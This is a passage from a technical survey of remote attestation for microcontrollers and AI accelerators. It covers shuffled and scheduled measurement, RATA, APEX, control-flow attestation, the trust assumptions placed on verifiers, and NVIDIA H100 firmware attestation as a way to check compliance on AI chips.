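| Sancus | Processor circuits | The hardware | 1.3 million cycles for 4 KB; 12 times VRASED's added look-up tables | Flaws are hard to repair; no DMA protection |
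| TrustLite, TyTAN | Execution-aware memory protection unit | The hardware and the software that sets its rules | Changes to the memory protection unit and exception engine | Malware can move during a measurement (shown for TrustLite) |
| HYDRA | seL4 and virtual memory | The hardware, signed boot, seL4's assumptions and the attestation process | 58 ms for 1 MB at 1 GHz | Most of the code is unverified; DMA needs an IOMMU |
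| SIMPLE | Checks on every application | The MicroVisor and its installer | 2.64 s for 32 KB at 16 MHz | Physical reprogramming removes the guard |
| PISTIS | Checks on every application, plus existing flash protection | Unverified checking code and its installer | 7.4 s for 64 KB at 8 MHz; applications 53% slower on average | Working memory can change during a measurement |
| Arm token with a MAC | The chip's isolated secure software | That software and the boot code | Less flash memory than signatures need | Firmware hashes date from startup |
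| Smart-meter design | Trusted execution environment | The hardware, the secure software and the manufacturer | About 25 KB of memory for 512 items | Does not measure the running code |

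## What a memory measurement misses: changes between checks and the code that ran

A correct tag shows that the prover's memory matched the reference values when the attestation code read it. Malware can evade this check by moving within memory during the measurement, by erasing itself beforehand and returning afterwards, or by leaving program memory unchanged and interfering with how the device runs the correct code.

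Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices*, distinguish malware that moves around in memory from malware that comes and goes. Stopping the device during a measurement defeats only the first kind.

### Malware that moves during the measurement

VRASED lets nothing else run during a measurement, so the attested memory stays unchanged throughout (temporal consistency). This can interrupt the device's work for seconds.

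*Remote attestation of IoT devices via SMARM* (2018) introduced shuffled measurement, which allows interruptions but hides the order in which the attestation code reads memory. It works as follows:

1. The attestation code divides the memory into *n* equal blocks.
2. It computes a seed from the key and the challenge, and uses the seed to shuffle the block numbers.
3. It turns off interrupts, feeds the next block in the shuffled order into the HMAC, and turns interrupts back on. It repeats this for every block.
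4. It sends the finished tag. The verifier has the same key and challenge, so it can reproduce the order and compute the expected tag.

Malware can run between blocks and count how many the code has read, but it can't tell which ones. The hardest malware to catch fits inside a single block and moves after every measurement. If it picks its next block at random, the chance that the code reads that block next is 1/*n*. It therefore escapes a whole pass with probability

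(1 − 1/*n*)^*n*

This probability is 32% for four blocks and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, for large *n*. Repeating the measurement with a new order each time multiplies the probabilities, so after seven passes the malware escapes less than once in 1,000 attempts. That chance is still far higher than the negligible one in VRASED's theorem. But malware that stays on the device has to escape every later check too, so regular attestation would very probably catch it.

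The original SMARM ran on HYDRA, which needs a larger processor. In *SMARM+*, Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026) moved it to a 110 MHz Arm microcontroller with TrustZone-M. TrustZone-M divides the chip into a Secure World, which holds the key and the shuffled order, and a Non-Secure World for all other software. The researchers ran SMARM alongside a task that had to repeat 10, 100 or 1,000 times a second, and measured how much of its normal frequency the task kept.

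Small blocks keep the interruptions short but require a longer list of block numbers, which takes up more protected memory. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon designed two versions that do not store the list. One keeps a single bit per block to mark which blocks it has read, and searches these bits for the next block. The other computes each block number as needed, using format-preserving encryption, a cipher whose outputs stay in the same range as its inputs.

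| Block size (bytes) | Task frequency kept | Protected memory for SMARM's list (bytes) | SMARM (ms) | One bit per block (ms) | Encryption (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | About 100% | 13,312 | 644 | 9,310 | 4,229 |
| 1,024 | About 100% | 576 | 490 | 526 | 726 |
| 4,096 | 27–32% | 112 | 481 | 484 | 553 |

Blocks of 1,024 bytes look like the best choice here. At that size, the one-bit version needs 64 bytes of protected memory and the encrypted version needs 16. The times are for one pass, so seven passes of ordinary SMARM would take about 3.4 seconds, although the device could keep working throughout.

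The one-bit version may have a timing leak. Interrupts stay on while the code searches for the next block. If the search stops as soon as it finds the block, its duration shows roughly where the block is, and malware could hide in memory that the code has already read. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon exclude side-channel attacks, yet the attacker in their security game can see when each block's measurement ends.

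Their definition of a secret order is also too weak, because the attacker wins the game only by predicting the entire order. A scheme that always read the same block first and shuffled the rest would meet the definition, but malware could escape it every time by moving into that block right after the block is measured. The actual designs shuffle every block, so this attack does not work on them.

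Shuffled measurement needs no custom circuit on a chip that already has TrustZone-M. The verifier can use its existing reference values, but it must recompute the tag over the whole memory for each shuffled order.

### Malware that leaves before the check

Even a perfectly consistent measurement doesn't show what was in memory an hour earlier. The time-of-check gap is the interval after or between measurements in which software can change undetected. Malware on an electricity meter could falsify readings all month and restore the original program just before the monthly check. The malware doesn't need to know the schedule, because the verifier's request passes through software it controls, so it can detect the request before the measurement starts.

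#### Scheduled self-measurement

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, remove the warning by having the device measure itself on a schedule. At each scheduled time *t*, the attestation code produces a record

M_t = ⟨ t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t)) ⟩

where mem_t is the memory at that time and H is a hash function. The device stores the records in ordinary memory, and the verifier collects them later. Malware can delete or reorder records but cannot forge one without the key, so the verifier treats a missing record as a sign of infection.

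How well this works depends on the time between measurements, T_M, and the time between collections, T_C. A device that measures itself hourly and reports daily sends 24 records at a time. A lasting infection could go unnoticed for up to T_M + T_C, which is 25 hours here. Collection requires no cryptography on the device, so a flood of false requests can't keep the device busy with measurements.

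The device needs a clock that software cannot change. Otherwise, malware could delete the record of a measurement that exposed it, turn the clock back and leave the device. The device would then make a clean record for the same time, and the malware could return and set the clock forward again. The verifier needs to know the measurement schedule and which software the device should have held at each time.

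Self-measurement reduces the time-of-check gap but doesn't eliminate it. Malware that arrives at a random time and stays for 40 minutes has a two-in-three chance of being present during an hourly measurement. Malware with access to the schedule can avoid every measurement. An irregular schedule makes avoidance harder, but a very brief infection can still start and end between two measurements.

Measuring often enough to catch malware that is present only between checks would leave the device little time for anything else. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* gives an example in which the fastest malware needs a million cycles, or an eighth of a second at 8 MHz, to run and erase itself. To catch it, the device would have to run its application for less than a million cycles between measurements. VRASED takes 3.6 million cycles to measure 4 KB, so the application would get less than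 22% of the processor's time.

#### A record of the last change

RATA, the design in the same paper, instead records when program memory last changed. It adds a small circuit to VRASED that monitors every write by the processor or DMA. When a write reaches program memory, the circuit copies the current time into a protected field called LMT, for "latest modification time". Two rules govern the field:

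- G: { Mod(LMT) → reset }
- G: { Mod(AR) ↔ set_LMT }

Mod means that software or DMA writes to a region, AR is the attested program memory, and set_LMT is the signal that updates LMT. The first rule resets the chip if software or DMA tries to change LMT. The second updates LMT exactly when program memory changes. LMT lies inside the attested memory, so the tag covers it and malware cannot report an earlier time.

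Few cheap microcontrollers have a secure clock, so a second version of RATA uses the verifier's challenges as time stamps. If program memory has changed since the last attestation, the circuit copies the next genuine challenge into LMT. Otherwise, LMT keeps its old value.

Suppose a device measures itself every hour on the hour and also answers the verifier at 09:00 and 17:00. Malware occupies its program memory for 40 minutes in between:

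| Time | Event | Program memory | LMT with a clock | LMT without a clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The owner installs an update | Clean | 08:00 | An older challenge |
| 09:00 | The verifier sends challenge C1 | Clean | 08:00 | C1 |
| 11:10 | Malware replaces the program | Infected | 11:10 | C1 |
| 11:50 | Malware restores the program | Clean | 11:50 | C1 |
| 17:00 | The verifier sends challenge C2 | Clean | 11:50 | C2 |

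At 17:00, ordinary attestation produces a valid tag for the clean program, so the verifier accepts the device. The self-measurements at 11:00 and 12:00 are also clean. RATA with a clock reports a change at 11:50. The last authorised change was at 08:00, so the verifier rejects the device. Without a clock, LMT holds C2 instead of C1, which shows that the program changed after the 09:00 check. The malware cannot avoid detection by erasing itself, because the erasure is also a write.

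The version without a clock works only if the device checks that requests are genuine. Otherwise, malware could restore the program at 11:50 and call the attestation code with the old challenge C1, so that LMT would still hold C1 at 17:00. VRASED's optional request check prevents this by requiring each request to carry a valid tag and a challenge higher than the last one.

RATA's designers defined its aim with a security game. The verifier chooses a start time t₀ and sends its challenge at t_att. Malware wins if the verifier accepts the expected contents M even though AR(t) ≠ M at some time t between t₀ and t_att. They proved that malware has a negligible chance of winning if VRASED is secure.

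The proof also assumes that the processor does not run code from data memory. RATA says this is true of OpenMSP430, but PISTIS had to protect MSP430 chips that can run code from data memory. On such a chip, malware that ran entirely from data memory would leave no trace in LMT unless another safeguard stopped it.

RATA can also raise false alarms. It updates LMT whenever the chip restarts, to catch anyone who reprograms the chip through a cable, so a power cut looks like a change to the program. The verifier needs another way to tell the two apart.

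Both versions add little hardware to VRASED. The version with a clock adds 4 registers and 13 look-up tables, and the version without one adds 27 registers and 57 look-up tables. With a clock, the verifier must store the time when it last authorised a change. Without one, it must store the challenge that LMT should hold and the time when it received the matching answer.

RATA also makes most checks faster. If the verifier already knows the program from an earlier check, the device can attest only the 32-byte LMT field to show that nothing has changed. For 8 KB of program memory at 8 MHz, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report that this takes roughly 50 ms, compared with 1 second for VRASED. After a change, the device has to measure the whole program again.

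### Correct code that may not have run

A device can always hold the right program and still send false data. Malware elsewhere in memory might make up a temperature reading without calling the sensor routine. SMART tried to address this by measuring the code and then jumping to it. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* argues that this shows only that the code started. A reset could stop the code halfway, or a DMA transfer could change the code or its output during the run.

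In APEX, the design in that paper, the verifier sends a challenge and specifies two regions of memory, one for the code and one for its output. The device stores these details, runs the code, and then calls VRASED to compute an attestation tag over the code, the output, the stored details and a one-bit flag called EXEC. The verifier accepts the output only if the tag is correct for EXEC = 1.

No software can write to EXEC. The hardware can change it from 0 to 1 only when the program counter reaches the first instruction of the chosen code. It sets the flag back to 0 if any of the following happens:

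- The program counter enters the code anywhere except at its first instruction, or leaves from anywhere except its last.
- An interrupt occurs or DMA becomes active while the code is running.
- The processor or DMA writes to the code region.
- Anything except the chosen code writes to the output region.
- Anything changes the stored challenge or the boundaries of the two regions.
- The chip resets.

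The flag goes to 1 when the run starts, but it can still be 1 during attestation only if the code reached its last instruction. Changing the challenge clears the flag. Otherwise, malware could run the code once, wait hours for a new challenge, and obtain a valid proof for the old output.

After a violation of these rules, the device keeps working but cannot produce a valid proof until it runs the code again from the beginning. Most of VRASED's rules restart the chip instead.

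The APEX paper describes a fire sensor built with one routine that reads the temperature and humidity and another that sounds a buzzer for two seconds. The proof shows that the right code read the right input port, but someone could still hold a lighter under the sensor, so the paper's description of such devices as sensors and actuators that "cannot lie" is too strong. Requiring the code to run without interruption is also a drawback, because any interrupt during the buzzer's two seconds would invalidate the proof.

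APEX adds 12% more look-up tables, 2% more registers and 9 bytes of memory to a chip with VRASED. At 8 MHz, producing a proof for code and output totaling 8 KB takes about 900 ms, not counting the time to run the code. The verifier has to know the exact code and where it and its output belong in memory, but not which path the code took.

### Correct code on the wrong path

That last point leaves room for an attack. If the code has a memory bug, an attacker can make its instructions run in an unintended order without changing any of them. Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues (2024), in *TRACES*, give an example with six blocks of code, A to F. Block A checks a variable and continues to either B or C. B calls a function, E, and C calls another, F. Both paths end at D, so the only valid sequences are:

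- A, B, E, D
- A, C, F, D

Suppose E copies an input into memory without checking that it fits. An attacker can send an input long enough to overwrite E's return address, so that E returns to C instead of D. The device then runs A, B, E, C, F, D. Its program memory is unchanged, so VRASED and RATA detect nothing. If all six blocks lie inside APEX's code region, EXEC stays at 1, so APEX doesn't detect the attack either.

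Control-flow attestation detects the attack by recording the destination of each jump, call and return. The tag covers both this log and the program. The verifier compares the log with the paths the program allows and finds a return from E to C that is not one of them.

#### One hash or a full log

Early designs condensed the whole path into a single hash, which takes almost no space. But the verifier then needs the hash of every valid path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of branches. A program with 30 independent two-way branches has over a billion paths. A wrong hash also doesn't show what the attacker did. More recent designs therefore keep the full log, which the verifier can check one step at a time.

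#### How the device writes the log

Dedicated hardware can record branches without changing the program, but it is too large for the smallest chips. APEX compares three such designs. LiteHAX, the one that needs the least hardware, would nearly double the number of look-up tables in an MSP430 and need 150 KB of dedicated memory, more than twice what the chip can address.

Tiny-CFA instead adds logging instructions to the program and runs it under APEX. The log goes into APEX's output region, so Tiny-CFA needs no hardware beyond APEX's. But the extra instructions made three test programs 85% larger on average. Designs for chips with TrustZone-M also modify the program, adding a call to the Secure World at each branch that needs logging. In both cases, the verifier needs a copy or hash of the modified program, because malware that removed the logging instructions could hide its path.

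#### Shrinking the log

A full log can soon outgrow a microcontroller's memory. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) shortens the log in two ways. Branches in a small program usually lead to nearby addresses, so the device records the first part of an address only when it changes. It then applies a Huffman code, which gives the most common values the shortest codes. In the paper's example, the 32-bit address 0x08246188 first shrinks to 0x6188 and then to two bits.

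The verifier works out the Huffman code from earlier logs and sends it to the device in an authenticated request, so the device avoids most of the work. On six applications, the two methods together reduced the logs by 69–90%. Tyler and colleagues then added an earlier method, SpecCFA, which replaces sequences of expected branches with short symbols. All three methods together reduced the logs by 91.5–99.7%, and the verifier could still recover every step.

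These savings depend on the device behaving much as it did before. Tyler and colleagues built their Huffman codes from earlier logs of the same applications. An attack would probably make the program follow unusual paths and produce a log that compresses less well, so a designer should not size the memory for the best case.

#### Getting the log to the verifier

A compromised device can withhold a log that would expose the attack. The missing log is suspicious, but without it the verifier can't learn which bug the attacker used. TRACES therefore uses a supervisor in the Secure World, which takes control when a timer expires, the program finishes or the log is full. The supervisor sends the log repeatedly and keeps the program paused until the verifier replies. The verifier can also order a repair, such as erasing the data memory or installing an update.

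TRACES runs on existing chips with TrustZone-M, but the verifier must be available whenever the device reports. A lost connection stops the program, which might be acceptable for a sensor but dangerous for a pump.

#### Attacks that leave the path unchanged

An attacker can also corrupt a value without changing the path the program takes, for example by altering the dose in a syringe pump. DIALED extends Tiny-CFA to log the program's inputs too. The verifier can then run the same program on those inputs and check each step. DIALED needs no hardware beyond APEX, but it made the three test programs 130% larger on average, and the verifier has to emulate the device.

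In their 2024 overview, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report that no control-flow or data-flow attestation design had been formally verified. The proofs for VRASED, RATA and APEX do not extend to Tiny-CFA and DIALED, because nobody had proved that the instrumentation tool inserts the logging instructions correctly.

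## What the protocols assume about the verifier

The designs so far assume the worst about the prover and the best about the verifier. A verdict is only worth something if the verifier does five things:

- It treats the device honestly and sends requests only to check it.
- It keeps its copy of the key secret.
- It knows exactly what the attested memory should hold.
- It chooses a fresh challenge for every request.
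- It reports the result truthfully to whoever relies on it.

The designers stated some of these assumptions explicitly. Francillon and colleagues note that a malicious verifier could force a device to run the protocol at will, but they "assume that Chal is honest", where Chal is their name for the verifier. In the VRASED paper, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define the verifier as trusted. The last assumption stays implicit, probably because the verifier in these papers is also the party that uses the verdict. The prover is the only attacker in both papers' security games, so their security claims do not cover a dishonest verifier.

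To know the expected memory, a VRASED verifier needs a complete copy of the firmware, not just a hash of it, because the one-time key changes with every challenge. A manufacturer that treats its firmware as a trade secret would have to give it to every verifier. ERASMUS avoids this by computing the MAC over a hash of the memory.

The challenge must also be unpredictable. Otherwise, malware could restore the clean program, run the attestation code with a future challenge, save the tag and reinstall itself. VRASED's security game rules this out by drawing the challenge at random.

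### Who installs the key

El Defrawy and colleagues assume that SMART's prover and verifier already share a key, which someone loads at the factory or later. They "do not address the details of this procedure" but sketch two options. The factory could write the key once, so that nobody can change it, or an authorised party such as the verifier could replace the key through a special channel without being able to read the old one. They left the second option to future work. VRASED keeps its key in ROM, which amounts to the first option.

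If keys are fixed and someone copies the verifier's key database, the owner has to replace every chip whose key was in it. Replaceable keys avoid this, but whoever controls key replacement can install a key they know.

Both options also leave open who else has seen the key. The factory that writes it or any contractor that programs the chips could keep a copy, and anyone with a copy can do everything the verifier can.

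### Why a tag convinces only the verifier

A secure MAC stops people without the key from making valid tags. It offers no protection against the verifier, which needs the key to check them. In the notation of Francillon and colleagues, let *c* be a challenge and *m* the expected memory:

1. Verify(*k*, (*c*, *m*), α) = 1 exactly when α = Attest(*k*, (*c*, *m*)).
2. The verifier knows *k*, *c* and *m*, and Attest is a deterministic algorithm that any computer can run.
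3. The verifier can therefore compute α* = Attest(*k*, (*c*, *m*)) without contacting the device.
4. By step 1, Verify(*k*, (*c*, *m*), α*) = 1.

For VRASED, α* is HMAC(HMAC(K, *c*), *m*). In the toy example, the key 23, the challenge 58 and the clean memory give 41, even if the device is switched off.

Attest produces exactly one token for each state, so α* is identical to the token an honest device would have sent. A third party cannot tell from the record whether the device or the verifier made it, even if the third party has the key. The verifier can fabricate a failure just as easily, by computing the token for a memory that contains malware.

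In the smart-meter design by Shakiba and colleagues, a server checks the HMACs. If the electricity company runs that server and a household disputes its bill, the company cannot use the HMAC to prove what the meter reported, because it could have computed the HMAC itself.

Choosing the challenge does not help a third party, since the verifier can use the shared key to compute the answer to any challenge. If several verifiers share one key, any of them can help an infected device deceive the others.

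### The verifier as a threat to the device

In *Remote Attestation for Low-End Embedded Devices*, Brasser, Rasmussen and colleagues (2016) looked at the protocol from the prover's side. They observed that earlier work had mostly avoided the case of an honest device and a malicious verifier. They considered verifier impersonation, denial of service and replayed requests, all of which let someone run the attestation code without permission.

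Requests take almost no work to send but a lot to answer. VRASED takes 0.45 seconds to measure 4 KB, so three false requests a second would take up all of the device's time. If the device measures 64 KB, one request every seven seconds is enough.

Requests can also expose private data. SMART lets the requester choose which addresses to measure, so a verifier can ask for a tag over a single byte, compute the tag for each of the 256 possible values, and see which one matches. Reading the device's entire 4 KB of working memory this way would take 4,096 requests, or a little over three minutes at SMART's 48 ms for a short input. The verifier would need about a million HMAC computations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

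An outsider without the key can't read memory this way. But SMART does not check who sent a request, so an outsider can send the same request twice and compare the tags to learn whether the memory has changed. Unless the device's application filters requests, anyone on the network can also use SMART's optional jump to choose which of the device's code runs next, and that code runs with interrupts off.

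De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues call it "paramount" to authenticate the verifier when requests can specify memory regions. Authentication keeps outsiders away, but the real verifier will always pass it. Fixing the attested region in advance, which VRASED also supports, protects better against the verifier. The verifier can then guess unknown contents only if it already knows nearly all of the region.

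### VRASED's optional check on requests

The optional version of VRASED builds on the protocol by Brasser and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, Chal, that is higher than any it has used before, together with the token HMAC(K, Chal).
2. The device's application writes both to fixed addresses and calls the attestation code.
3. The attestation code discards the request if Chal is not higher than the last accepted challenge, or if the token is wrong.
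4. Otherwise, it derives a one-time key from K and the token, and uses that key to compute the tag over the memory.
5. It saves Chal as the last accepted challenge.

Step 4 has to differ from standard VRASED because the verifier now sends standard VRASED's one-time key over the network as the token. If step 4 still used that key, anyone who intercepted the token could forge the tag.

The device has to remember the last accepted challenge when its power is off, so VRASED keeps it in a region of flash memory called CTR. Two extra rules protect this region from other software and from DMA:

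- G: { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ Wen ∧ (Daddr ∈ CTR) → reset }
- G: { DMAen ∧ (DMAaddr ∈ CTR) → reset }

Without them, malware could lower the stored value, and an outsider could then replay old requests. To let the attestation code update CTR, the designers also had to relax the rule on where that code can write.

The VRASED paper's overhead table omits this version, but its other figures are enough to estimate the extra time. Checking a token takes one HMAC over 32 bytes, or four blocks of SHA-256. At VRASED's speed, this takes about 28 ms at 8 MHz and adds about 6% to the time for a 4 KB measurement. Each accepted request also requires a write to flash memory, which wears out with use.

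The check makes flooding harder but does not stop it. The device still spends 28 ms rejecting each false token, so an attacker needs about 36 requests a second to flood it instead of three. The counter stops replays, but an attacker who holds back 100 genuine requests can deliver them later in quick succession, and the device will answer them all. A trustworthy clock on the device would let it reject old requests, as HYDRA does.

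Anyone with the key could forge a request carrying the highest possible challenge. The device would then save that value and reject every later request from the real verifier.

Bognar and colleagues, and later Van Dijck and colleagues, found timing leaks in this check. These leaks therefore matter more than they would if the check only defended against flooding. An attacker who can tell how many bytes of a guess are right needs at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses to find a token. At 28 ms each, that takes under four minutes if the timing measurements are free of noise.

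Forged tokens could even defeat attestation. This version only requires each challenge to be larger than the last, so a verifier that counts up by one makes its challenges predictable. Malware that forged the next hundred tokens could restore the clean program once, collect a hundred valid tags and then stay on the device through the next hundred checks. The verifier can prevent this by increasing the challenge by a large random amount each time.

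Requests can do more in some later designs. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents VERSA, which uses VRASED to check whether a trusted controller has authorised a program to read the device's sensors. Someone who stole the controller's key could authorise malware to use a microphone or camera.

A device that measures itself on a schedule does not need to authenticate requests, as Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik explain in *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement*. But the verifier can still forge records, because it also has the secret key.

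### Separate keys

The VRASED paper calls for a unique key in each device. Unique keys limit the damage from a leak and also stop an infected device from using a clean device's answer. VRASED's tag depends on the key, the challenge and the memory, but not on the device's identity. If two devices had the same key and firmware, an infected one could therefore forward its challenge to the clean one and return the answer as its own.

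The protocols do not reduce the verifier's power, since it has all the keys. VRASED's keys are 64 bytes long, so the keys for a million devices fit in 64 MB, and one theft could expose them all.

A device could also hold a different key for each verifier. One verifier could then no longer forge an answer that another would accept, so the verifiers would not have to trust each other. Each verifier would have to install its own key, though, because a manufacturer that installed them all could deceive every verifier. Even with separate keys, the tags would prove nothing to anyone other than the verifiers.

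### Separating the verifier from the user of the verdict

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues follow a model from the IETF, an internet standards body, that divides attestation into several roles. The verifier checks the evidence, and a separate relying party decides what to do with the result. Other parties supply the reference values and vouch for the hardware.

Separating the verifier from the relying party means fewer parties hold the shared key, and a relying party without the key cannot forge tags. But it also cannot check the verifier's verdicts, so it has to trust the verifier completely. This is true even if the verifier signs its verdicts, because a signature shows only who issued them.

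One way to limit the verifier is to put the key in a sealed hardware module that checks tags but never outputs them. The derivation above would then fail at step 2, because the operator would not know the key. The operator could still lie about the module's result, unless the module signed it. Even then, the relying party would have to trust the module's manufacturer and whoever loaded the key.

### Untrusted proxy verifiers

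*SCRAPS* (Petzi, Ben Yahya and colleagues, 2022) replaces the central verifier with a smart contract, a program that the computers in a blockchain network run and check together. The paper's example is a city where residents install air-quality sensors and sell the readings. The smart contract checks each sensor's evidence against the approved software configurations, which manufacturers publish on the blockchain. Buyers read the results from several of the network's computers.

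SCRAPS uses evidence that anyone can verify. A shared key would not work because every computer that ran the check would need it, and could then forge tags.

SCRAPS also reduces the load on devices, because many buyers can use one stored result. In simulations with 10,000 devices, it cut attestation overhead by 70% compared with an earlier design called LegIoT. Reusing results assumes that a device stays clean for a minimum time after passing a check, and it lengthens the time-of-check gap.

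No single verifier can falsify a result in SCRAPS, but the protocol instead relies on trust in the manufacturers and the network as a whole. Petzi and colleagues write that, in networks using an agreement protocol called PBFT, at least (n − 1)/3 of the n computers must be uncompromised. This seems to be a slip, because PBFT tolerates at most (n − 1)/3 compromised computers. In a network of ten, at least seven must be honest.

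*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cloud service as the proxy. The device owner sets up the keys and must authorise each attestation. The cloud then sends out the challenges, checks the MACs and records which devices are in good order. Each device needs a hardware or software TPM.

Hsu and colleagues assume that the cloud is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol while trying to learn secrets. They also exclude denial of service. This threat model is milder than the paper's full title suggests, which describes the proxy as "untrusted". The cloud has the key it needs to recompute the MACs, so it could also forge them.

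The owner has one check that doesn't depend on the cloud. Each device's TPM stores a secret that the cloud doesn't have, and releases it only if the recorded firmware hashes match the approved ones. The owner and the device both need this secret to derive the key for their next connection. If the cloud wrongly reported that a device's firmware was approved, the connection should still fail.

However, an ordinary TPM releases a secret to the software that asked for it. Malware that arrived after startup, and so did not change the recorded hashes, could copy the secret and keep using it. ESAU stops the cloud from controlling devices without permission, but everyone except the owner still has to trust its verdicts.

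### Verification code supplied with the evidence

Each kind of protected hardware has its own evidence format, and a verifier normally needs separate code for each. A bug in any of that code could let an attacker take over the verifier and falsify its results for every other kind of hardware.

In TrustMee, a design by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, the prover supplies or points to the code that checks its evidence. The verifier runs this code in a sandbox to isolate it from the rest of the system, and includes a hash of the code in its signed result so that the relying party can see which code produced the verdict. For one type of AMD evidence, this added less than 3 ms when the verifier's own software did the cryptography.

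An infected prover could supply code that accepts everything, so the verifier or relying party must have a list of approved code or signers. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that the approved code interprets the evidence correctly and that no attacker controls the verifier.

TrustMee moves some trust from the verifier's operator to whoever writes the checking code, which will often be the hardware manufacturer. It also makes that trust visible. But the verifier still signs the result, and a dishonest verifier could sign a false result without running the code.

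The approach fits signed evidence much better than MACs. The supplied code would need the shared key to check a MAC, and malicious code could leak that key through its output. With signed evidence, a relying party could run the same code itself instead of trusting the verifier's result.

### Proofs that anyone can check

Public verification lets anyone check the device's answer, so the verifier no longer has a special position. Dushku, Rabbani and colleagues designed *PROVE* to provide this as an alternative to a central trusted verifier. The simplest way to make an answer publicly verifiable is to have the device sign it. A verifier can use the public key to check an answer but not to produce one, so it can't fabricate a pass, and the derivation for MACs no longer applies.

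A verifier working with a dishonest device owner could collect a signed answer while the device was clean and present it months later as new. To rule this out, a third party needs to know that nobody could have predicted the challenge before a certain time, for example because it contains a random number that the third party supplied.

Anyone checking the signature also has to trust whoever vouches for the public key. A manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to an ordinary computer rather than a protected chip. The reference values also need a trustworthy source. Attackers may be able to use public evidence to identify devices that run outdated firmware. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the firmware version while showing that it is on an approved list.

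VRASED's monitor could protect a private key the same way it protects a shared key. The attestation code would need verified signature software, a larger ROM and probably more reserved memory. The designers would also have to redo the parts of the proof that concern HMAC.

### One chip and three possible verifiers

Suppose a rule requires an AI accelerator to run approved firmware, and the chip proves this with a shared-key MAC.

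A regulator that holds the key can check that the chip complies, as long as nobody else has a copy. If the manufacturer installed the key, it could answer in the chip's place. The bigger problem is that when the regulator finds a violation, the owner can claim that the regulator forged the tag, and a court could not settle the question from the record. Attestation would still help the regulator decide which chips to send inspectors to examine. That may be enough within one country, where courts and auditors can examine the regulator's conduct.

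The manufacturer is the easiest verifier to set up, because it already has the firmware and can install the keys. Some manufacturers already run verification services. But a regulator relying on the manufacturer would receive only a verdict, from a company that sells the chips and may have written any faulty firmware. If the chip signed its answers and the manufacturer published the reference values, the regulator could repeat the check itself, though it would still depend on the manufacturer for those values and for the certificate on the chip's public key.

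The hardest case is a verifier that is a rival state, because neither side trusts the other. The owner's government would worry that the rival could invent violations, block later checks with a very high challenge or read the chip's memory in small pieces. The rival would worry that a manufacturer in the owner's country had kept a copy of the key and could forge passes. The rival could remove that worry by installing its own key, but the owner's government would still have no defence against false accusations. In either case, neither state could prove its claims to a third.

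Signatures are better here because both states can check the same answer, and neither can forge it with the public key. They can compute the challenge as a hash of two random numbers, one from each state, so that neither can pass off an old answer as new. They would have to agree on the reference values, probably by reviewing the firmware together. The chip should generate its private key internally, so that no manufacturer or government has a copy. The rival would still have to be confident that the owner, who physically holds the chip, cannot extract the key.

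## How AI accelerators attest their firmware today

Some AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), already sign their attestation reports with a private key, so a verifier can check a report but not forge one. NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver, reading the open parts of NVIDIA's code and comparing their findings with NVIDIA's patents.

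The H100 attests itself as part of confidential computing, which lets customers rent a machine without trusting its operator. The customer's software runs on the main processor (CPU) in an encrypted virtual machine the operator cannot read. The software sends work to the GPU over a connection the operator can tap, so it first acts as the verifier and checks the GPU. Under the threat model, the operator can control the host's software, replace the GPU's firmware or unplug the card, but cannot open the chip package and probe inside.

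### From power-on to a signed report

Three management processors inside the H100, called FSP, GSP and SEC2, take part in starting it securely. Each is a microcontroller.

1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip (the external root of trust) checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. The FSP's own boot ROM checks it too.
2. The driver places the GSP's first program in ordinary host memory and sends the FSP its address and signature. The FSP copies the program and then verifies the signature.
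3. The first program copies the GSP's main firmware into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.
4. The GSP starts SEC2, though NVIDIA has not published how.

The FSP is right to copy the program from host memory before checking it, because the operator controls that memory. If the FSP checked the program before copying it, an attacker could swap the program between the two steps.

The GPU also needs a key to sign with. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret into fuses on the chip. The GPU mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key pair. In outline,

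(sk, pk) = KeyGen(f(s, m))

where s is the fused secret, m is the firmware measurements, sk is the private key that signs reports and pk is the matching public key. Different firmware therefore gets a different key pair, much as altered code gets a different key in Sancus.

This should keep an old, flawed version of the firmware from obtaining the private key of a newer one. But the old version would have its own valid key pair, so the certificate for pk would also have to show which firmware the key belongs to, to prevent the old version from being accepted as the newer one.

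The verifier then does the following:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates. They cover the attestation key, the individual GPU, the NVIDIA authority that provisioned it, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root key. The verifier substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one.
2. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
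3. It requests the report and checks its signature with pk. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component, and a block that identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the records.
5. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

SMART and VRASED leave out public-key cryptography because it was too large and slow for their microcontrollers. The H100 does not have that limitation, but its attestation chain still begins with a secret that most of the chip's own software must not be able to read, which is the problem SMART was designed to solve.

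It is unclear which processor uses that secret. NVIDIA said in a 2023 talk that the FSP handles attestation, but its patents describe SEC2 as handling it. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant because users have to trust both processors. But it would matter to anyone trying to prove which code can read the key.

### What the report leaves out

The 64 records cover components such as firmware and configuration settings. The report gives the driver's version, and some of the hashes presumably cover the GPU firmware that comes with the driver. The driver runs on the CPU, where the GPU cannot measure it, so the customer has to rely on the CPU's own attestation for the driver's code.

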